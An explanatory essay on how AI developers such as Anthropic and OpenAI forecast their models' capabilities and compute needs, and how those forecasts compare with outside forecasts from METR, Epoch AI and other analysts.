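# Comparing AI developers' forecasts of capability and compute with outside forecasts

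## What is being forecast, and why compare an insider's forecast with an outsider's?

Companies that train the most advanced AI models forecast what their next models will be able to do, when those models will reach some milestone, and how many chips and how much electricity the work will take. Survey panels, research groups and individual analysts outside the companies forecast the same things. Governments, investors and safety researchers rely on both kinds of forecast, and the two often differ.

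In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. But that autumn Ryan Greenblatt, an analyst outside the company, put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

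Part of that gap came from Anthropic's wording, which gave no probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while the "could" in other company statements sounds like much less. Greenblatt assumed 50% and proposed that the forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of three things: run AI research without human help, do the research that people can do remotely in most scientific fields, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

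The rest of the gap came from different expectations of how fast AI would improve. Greenblatt relied mainly on a trend from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Extended to the end of 2026, the trend predicted models that could complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, far short of automating research. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models reached the 3-hour mark in April, eight months early, so the outsider's trend was too slow. But this faster progress did not make Anthropic's date right. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by an Anthropic co-founder reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating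 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The disagreement between the forecasts gave readers intermediate numbers to check before Anthropic's date arrived, whereas Anthropic's forecast alone gave them only the date.

### Units of capability and units of compute

A capability forecast is a dated statement, ideally with probabilities, of what AI systems will be able to do. The simplest forecasts predict a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Such scores are easy to check but hard to extrapolate. Todd admits he misread early ones. Under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%,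 not one from 10% to 12%. And once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can't measure further progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast 2035 scores on tests hard enough for 2035's models, because nobody has written those tests.

METR addresses that problem with the time horizon. It times skilled people on tasks that take them between a second and a working day, and uses those times to measure the tasks' difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

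The podcast host Rob Wiblin adds some cautions in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The tasks are mostly tidy software problems, which AI does best. The people METR times are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb for a 50% success rate is that models always complete about a third of such tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every task. By July 2026 the best models had also reached the top of the range METR could measure.

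The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on about 40 benchmarks into one number. Scales of this type assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and estimate both together from the whole table of scores. A model is expected to get almost everything right on benchmarks far below its capability and almost nothing right on those far above it. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests. The units are arbitrary, so forecasters mostly discuss rates of change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured frontier progress on such a scale at 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and projected that the frontier would reach about 4.4 units in October 2028 if that rate continued. It describes this as a naive forecast, since slower growth in computing power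 or a speed-up from AI-run research would change the rate.

A forecast of when a milestone will arrive needs a definition of the milestone, though not a scale. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning when a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

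A compute forecast is a dated estimate of the chips, power, operations or money that AI training and use will take. Each of these units can be roughly converted into the others. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a 100-day training run. Power is the natural unit for whole sites. A reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* at the forum LessWrong expected training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Investors naturally use money, and Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion.

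The conversion from dollars to chips is the easiest to get wrong. The price of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year for a decade, Wiblin says, but between December 2025 and July 2026 the rent on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half. A forecaster could therefore have predicted spending exactly and still greatly overestimated how much computing it would buy.

### Medians, ranges and probabilities

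For example, Todd predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. Most other forecasters expected 3 hours.

Six hours, taken alone, is a point forecast. It is a median if Todd thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below it. A headline number can also be a mode, meaning the single most likely outcome. The dates in *AI 2027* were modes, and the medians were later. A range shows how unsure the forecaster is if it comes with a probability, because a range meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten should be much wider than one meant to contain it half the time.

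The same belief can also be stated as a probability, such as the chance that METR reports an 80% horizon of at least 3 hours by 31 December 2026. Forecasters fix a rule beforehand for settling, or resolving, the question, and here the rule is to use METR's published figure. According to Todd, this question would have resolved "yes" in April.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Judging calibration takes a record of forecasts, which scoring rules can turn into a number. Even a calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time, so Redwood Research warns against reading too much into a miss on Anthropic's prediction alone. Todd's formal record has only five forecasts. Three outcomes fell within the stated range, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress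 than occurred. A single surprise, that AI sped up, could explain both misses. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

For the biggest milestones, even judging whether a forecast came true may require inside information. Redwood Research notes that a company's employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated their research. Everyone else might have to wait until the company released the model.

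### What developers can see, and what they have to sell

A developer has models that nobody outside has used, and it knows which training runs it has scheduled and which chips and power it has under contract. This advantage is greatest for compute forecasts a year or two ahead, because the developer has already made most of the decisions for that period.

Events in the second half of 2026 showed how much the unreleased models matter. In July, Wiblin looked at Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Claude Mythos had jumped above the old trend, but its successor two months later seemed to show progress back at the old rate. Wiblin tentatively concluded that the jump came from a one-off increase in model size. This was a sensible reading of the public data, but it was out of date within four months. At the time, Anthropic was completing training runs on further models that the public could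 not see. When METR included those models, it estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic's own published figure, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was lower, at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer models.

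But developers also have products to sell and investors to persuade, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Commenting on a *Politico* interview with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such forecasts from labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy, though he took Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's newsletter. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the forecasts are wrong. In Todd's tally of the previous 18 months, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated progress most. "Slightly" is generous, since Todd's rule is that what leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen, or up to three times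 as long, but the leaders were right about the direction.

Two surveys from August 2026 offer partial evidence on whether insiders expect more of AI because they see more of it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, found that 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The two groups roughly agreed about current AI, with about a quarter of each thinking it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues from this agreement that privileged access can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because access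 ought to change views of the present too.

That argument is good but incomplete, because somebody who has watched three unreleased models arrive in quick succession has learned about the rate of improvement, which is exactly what the groups disagree about. Familiarity with AI also accounts for some of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic staff. The surveys can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of a company's shared culture or interests.

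Outside forecasters usually have no product that depends on the answer, and some have a measured track record. But they have less information than insiders, and they usually get it later. An arrangement like METR's reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

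### Catching errors, exposing bias, combining forecasts

People compare forecasts for three purposes. The least demanding is catching errors, since one good objection is enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside forecasts get corrected too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

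Bias is consistent error in one direction, and detecting it takes a series of comparisons on one quantity. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work, is a good candidate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, which averaged 4x, with Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x and a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x. Staff may overrate their tools, but the three figures don't measure quite the same thing, and METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Outsiders can be biased too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. He also notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report, so anyone surprised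 by the report had been discounting a published figure.

Combining forecasts is the most promising reason to compare them, but also the one whose failures are hardest to notice. If one forecaster tends to aim high and another low, their average will often beat both. Averaging would not have helped in this way on FrontierMath. Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters' figures, but models had reached 94% by September. Averaging Todd's forecast with the lower ones would have made it less accurate. Statisticians use the term "error correlation" when forecasters tend to miss in the same direction, and shared evidence is an obvious cause.

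An inside forecast and an outside one can share evidence without anyone noticing. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build and train its own successors by the end of 2028. Blockport's *Anthropic Co‑Founder Predicts AI Could Self‑Improve by 2028* reports that his estimate drew on hundreds of public data points, which any outsider could have used. METR, by contrast, is an outsider that worked from Anthropic's private data. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Their agreement is some evidence that both interpreted the data correctly, but if the data were misleading, both would be wrong.

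## How do AI developers forecast what their models will be able to do?

Developers' forecasts range from remarks in interviews to equations fitted to experimental results. The most precise forecasts predict a quantity that few people outside the field care about. Forecasts of when AI will do research without human help are based mainly on trend lines and judgement.

### Scaling laws

Before a developer spends months on a large training run, it trains much smaller models in the same way and measures how their error shrinks as computing power grows. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve. A common form of the curve is

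L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the small runs supply a and b. The developer then reads off the loss at the compute of the planned run.

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

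Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem 10% of the time, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(pass rate). The pass rate then rises to 32%, 56% and 75% over three tenfold increases, so low pass rates from small models can support a forecast of a much higher one for a large model.

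OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The report also describes a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the trend would have been wrong.

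Even an accurate curve covers only one training recipe at a larger scale, so it can't predict the effect of a better recipe. It also misses gains from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. A scaling law also contains no dates, so forecasting when a capability will arrive requires a schedule of how much compute the developer will have and when.

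### Trend lines across releases

Developers can avoid these problems by forecasting from the trend across releases, without modeling what causes the improvement. They plot their models' scores by release date, fit a line and extend it. The slope reflects the combined effect of more compute, better methods and better scaffolds, and developers assume that this effect will continue at the same rate.

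Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this method to METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later, and the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. Anthropic inferred that models might handle tasks lasting days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 68 hours that December, and to about 540 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, a year after that. METR publishes these data, so an outsider can extend the same trend and get the same result, but this doesn't confirm Anthropic's forecast because both rely on the same data.

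Anthropic's other trend line uses data that outsiders mostly lack. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing document that accompanied the model in April, introduced an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few shared results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores don't match public ECI scores.

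To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only its models that set a new high, picks one as a breakpoint, and fits a straight line to the models on each side. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means progress at twice the old rate. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

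The range is so wide because the later line had very few models on it, and with so few, one unusually good model looks just like a faster trend. Suppose progress is a steady 14 points a year and one model adds a single jump of 6 points. If the breakpoint comes T years before that model, the slope after the break appears to be about 14 + 6/T points a year. A breakpoint two months earlier gives 50 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate, and one four and a half months earlier gives 30, or 2.1 times. A single jump would therefore have produced much the same pattern as Anthropic found. Later models can show which happened, because they run parallel to the old line after a single jump but keep pulling away from it after a real change of slope.

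Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the scale as of each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break at first. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, most of which were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely on the scale. The published error bars come from refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much a score depends on particular benchmarks, but not whether the whole collection is biased.

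Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but it didn't think AI-driven research was the reason. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers responsible, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time. This is also the evidence readers can check least, because Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found the contributions real but smaller than people had first thought. It also argued that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would speed up progress by much less than fourfold, since experiments also need compute. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, this implies that a fourfold gain makes progress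 only about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show that Mythos Preview itself accelerated progress. That is correct, but it also means the slope ratio can detect acceleration only after it has happened.

The next few releases seemed to support the single-jump explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later in April, scored 1 point above the old line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 put that model about as far above the line as Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered this inconsistent with compounding acceleration. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the jump as "a one-time event".

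Then in November the company reversed its interpretation. The card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reported that a change of slope now fitted the scores better than a one-time jump, and estimated the ratio at 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28).

The June evidence was weaker than Anthropic made it sound. Over two months, progress at 1.88 times the old rate would have added only about 2 points more than progress at the old rate, while the 95% interval around Mythos 5's score was 8 points wide. That score also fell from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, when Anthropic recalculated the scale with more data. The drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the old rate. Wiblin, the outsider who read the same chart in July, reached the same tentative conclusion as Anthropic, but this was not an independent check because both relied on the same few scores.

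### Staff surveys

Tests become uninformative once models pass them, so developers also ask their own researchers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The second answer is a forecast, with a probability and a deadline, but only Anthropic could check whether it was right. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

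Anthropic did not discuss the answers with respondents this time, but it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for its previous model. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias a survey downward if the interviewers question only the high answers.

The fourfold productivity figure came from a larger poll in March 2026, with 130 respondents from Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The poll was limited to those projects because Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs, and counting it would inflate the estimates. The poll was informal and voluntary, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. It offered a fixed set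 of answers and used a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have pulled estimates down. The comparison is also hard for people who have used AI every day for a year, because they have to imagine doing today's job without it. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than the poll's median.

People misjudge how AI affects their speed, even on work they have just finished. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at estimating the effect.

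METR (2026) raised this difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It also criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report only summarised the survey's results, so readers could not examine the answers.

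The reported gain also depends on whether the average is a mean or a median. According to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, heavy users of an earlier model reported a median gain of twofold and a mean gain of more than threefold. If the mean is used, a few very high answers can raise the headline figure by half.

Even a perfect productivity survey would measure only current gains. To forecast from it, a developer must also assume how those gains will grow as models improve and how much they will speed up research.

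### Forecasts in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A rule that applies only after a capability appears may come too late, so frameworks tend to include forecasts, sometimes only implicitly. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. This schedule assumed that a model would not go from clearly safe to dangerous within one such increase. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explicitly required staff to make an informal forecast of whether further training would improve test results before the next full round of testing.

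Anthropic's current policy includes a forecast in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. This second condition counts acceleration that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

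On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Ten weeks later, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, it updated its S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the US public. In the filing, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. Because the threshold includes the word "expect", the forecast had consequences under Anthropic's own rules before the event it predicted.

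Mowshowitz argues that the current models had already crossed the threshold, since 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits gave a slope ratio of at least 2. This doesn't quite follow, because the policy counts only acceleration caused by AI, while the slope ratio includes every cause, such as extra staff and compute. But the refits make it hard to be confident that the rate of progress had not doubled.

For the other condition, replacing researchers, Anthropic used to rely on tests that could rule the capability out. A model that failed research tasks that skilled people finish within a week could not replace those people. Mythos Preview then beat the best human results on almost all of these tasks, so the tests could no longer rule the capability out. In a newer test, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem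 that engineers later solved. Anthropic predicts that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. This prediction is helpful because Anthropic stated it before any model had reached that score. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85% and slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5.

Still, Anthropic gives the most weight to its staff's daily experience of working with each model. The official in charge of the policy makes a judgement from that experience, and Anthropic concedes that it's hard to show outsiders the basis for that judgement. Anthropic also warns investors in its S-1 that it has sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

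### Public statements by executives

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. These deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. The measure most favorable to his prediction is Anthropic's own code, since few companies can have adopted Claude faster. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline and two months after the second. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% prediction was already true inside Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure unless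 the two count different code. As a forecast about software in general, the claim was wrong on timing. But a forecast that AI's share would stay in single digits would have been much further off.

Even a correct forecast of this share would have been little help in estimating how much labour AI replaces. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, engineers could still have been writing more by hand than in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

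OpenAI's best-known date for a future AI capability was a goal. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "set internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (transcribed in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

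Setting a goal is different from forecasting that it will be met. A company can sensibly set a goal that it expects to miss half the time, and "may totally fail" would suit a 30% chance of success as well as a 70% one. The company can also move staff and chips towards the goal as the deadline approaches, so meeting it is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about something outside the company's control. Journalists soon blurred the difference. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" the intern, and by the following September eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described Altman as "predicting" it. The date is still some evidence of what OpenAI expected, because the company would hardly have set a goal eleven months away for something that it thought would take ten years.

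On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", a qualification that Fortune (2026) repeated. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined the term, and the new post did not mention the hundreds of thousands of chips.

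The published evidence fits that definition fairly well. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and agents' success rates had risen since January at several levels of task difficulty. As eWeek points out, the ratio of agent to human work measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition includes human direction, so this doesn't show that OpenAI missed its goal. But an outsider forecasting the intern in October 2025 would have had to guess how much help OpenAI would allow it.

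The goal for March 2028 has the same weakness, because "true automated AI researcher" could mean many things. Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that AI will be able to build and train its own successors by the end of 2028 also needs a precise definition, but because it gives a probability, anyone can score it once that definition is settled.

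## How are compute needs forecast, and how can outsiders check the figures?

Developers order most of their computing power at least a year before they use it, because it takes time to make the chips, put up a building and connect it to a power supply. Each order therefore depends on a forecast of how much computing power the developer will need. The orders also show up in suppliers' accounts, building permits and satellite photographs, so outsiders can check compute forecasts in ways that aren't possible for capability forecasts.

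### From expected use to an order for chips

Developers need compute for serving, also called inference, which means running finished models for customers. They also need it for research, which covers training runs, experiments and their employees' own use of AI. A simple forecast is

compute needed = (expected use ÷ use that one unit of compute can serve) + planned research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, at most 27% to serving paying customers, and the rest to serving free users.

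Efficiency gains can quickly change the compute needed to serve models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. Developers won't necessarily buy less compute as a result, because cheaper AI also attracts more use.

Suppose a developer uses a third of its compute to serve customers and two thirds for research. If it expects use to grow fivefold in a year, serving efficiency to rise 1.8-fold and research compute to triple, it will need 2.9 times its present compute. If it expects use to grow tenfold instead, it will need 3.9 times as much. Doubling the forecast of use raises the total by only about a third because research is the larger part. The developer also largely chooses how much compute to use for research, so an outsider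 could predict customer demand perfectly and still misjudge total compute by a wide margin.

The developer also has to decide when to order compute. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but new sites can take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that large AI data centres start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins.

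### Why an order isn't a best guess

In February 2026 Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion a year, so two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered enough compute for that and revenue reached only $800 billion, or the growth came a year late, he said there would be "no hedge on earth" against bankruptcy. So Anthropic ordered enough for strong growth, but less than tenfold growth would require.

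Patel objected that this caution didn't fit with Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027, since such a system would be worth trillions. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said the delay could be a year or two, or conceivably five. Outsiders therefore can't read a modest order as a sign that the company doubts its own capability forecast, because the order mainly reflects its revenue forecast.

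The order isn't a median forecast of revenue either. Amodei gave a simplified example in which $50 billion of serving compute supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute that the developer lacks then costs it $2 in lost margin, while each surplus dollar wastes $1. The standard rule for ordering stock under uncertain demand is to buy enough to cover demand with probability

2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67%

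which is more than the median. The risk of bankruptcy pushes the other way, since a company that fails can't make up the loss in a later year. Two things soften both errors. A developer can use surplus serving compute for research, and it can rent extra compute at short notice if it ordered too little.

Anthropic ordered too little compute for 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. The shortage was profitable at first. Sales grew much faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered, and revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei had told Patel that unexpectedly high demand would bring profits but leave less compute for research.

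In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have reported a profit of about $1.4 billion. So ordering too little computing hurt Anthropic's margins without endangering the company, as one would expect from Amodei's reasoning.

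### Needs, targets, announcements and contracts

A forecast of need is an estimate of how much compute a developer will use, while a target is how much it would like to have. An announced project has a named site or partner but may never go ahead. A binding contract obliges the developer to pay, sometimes for capacity it doesn't use. Journalists often call all of these "commitments", which makes plans seem to change more than they do.

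Altman said that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion through 2030. The two figures probably measure different things, so the lower one isn't necessarily a cut. Altman's figure comes to $47 billion per gigawatt, which is about what it costs to build and equip a data centre. OpenAI mostly rents, and Amodei puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion. If OpenAI's capacity grows by the same percentage each year, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, it will use about 51 gigawatt-years, which would cost $510–760 billion. The $600 billion figure is therefore compatible with the original plan. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over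 Anthropic to Investors* reports that in April OpenAI was still telling investors it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported in July that the projection had risen to $750 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cited $856 billion from a presentation that same month. Readers can't tell from either total how much more computing OpenAI expects to get. The company may have planned more capacity or earlier delivery. It may also have expected higher prices, since rents for older chips had risen by half since December.

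The largest gap between two OpenAI figures comes from counting contracts as capacity. In April the company announced it had reached its 10-gigawatt goal for the United States, years before the 2029 deadline. But by its own count it had only 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* explains that OpenAI had contracted three of the ten gigawatts in the previous 90 days, which is too little time to build that much capacity. Even in September, most of the 6 gigawatts OpenAI had contracted from Oracle were still in development, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026).

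Announcements are weaker evidence than contracts. Over the same period, OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in the company but took a $30 billion stake instead, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes.

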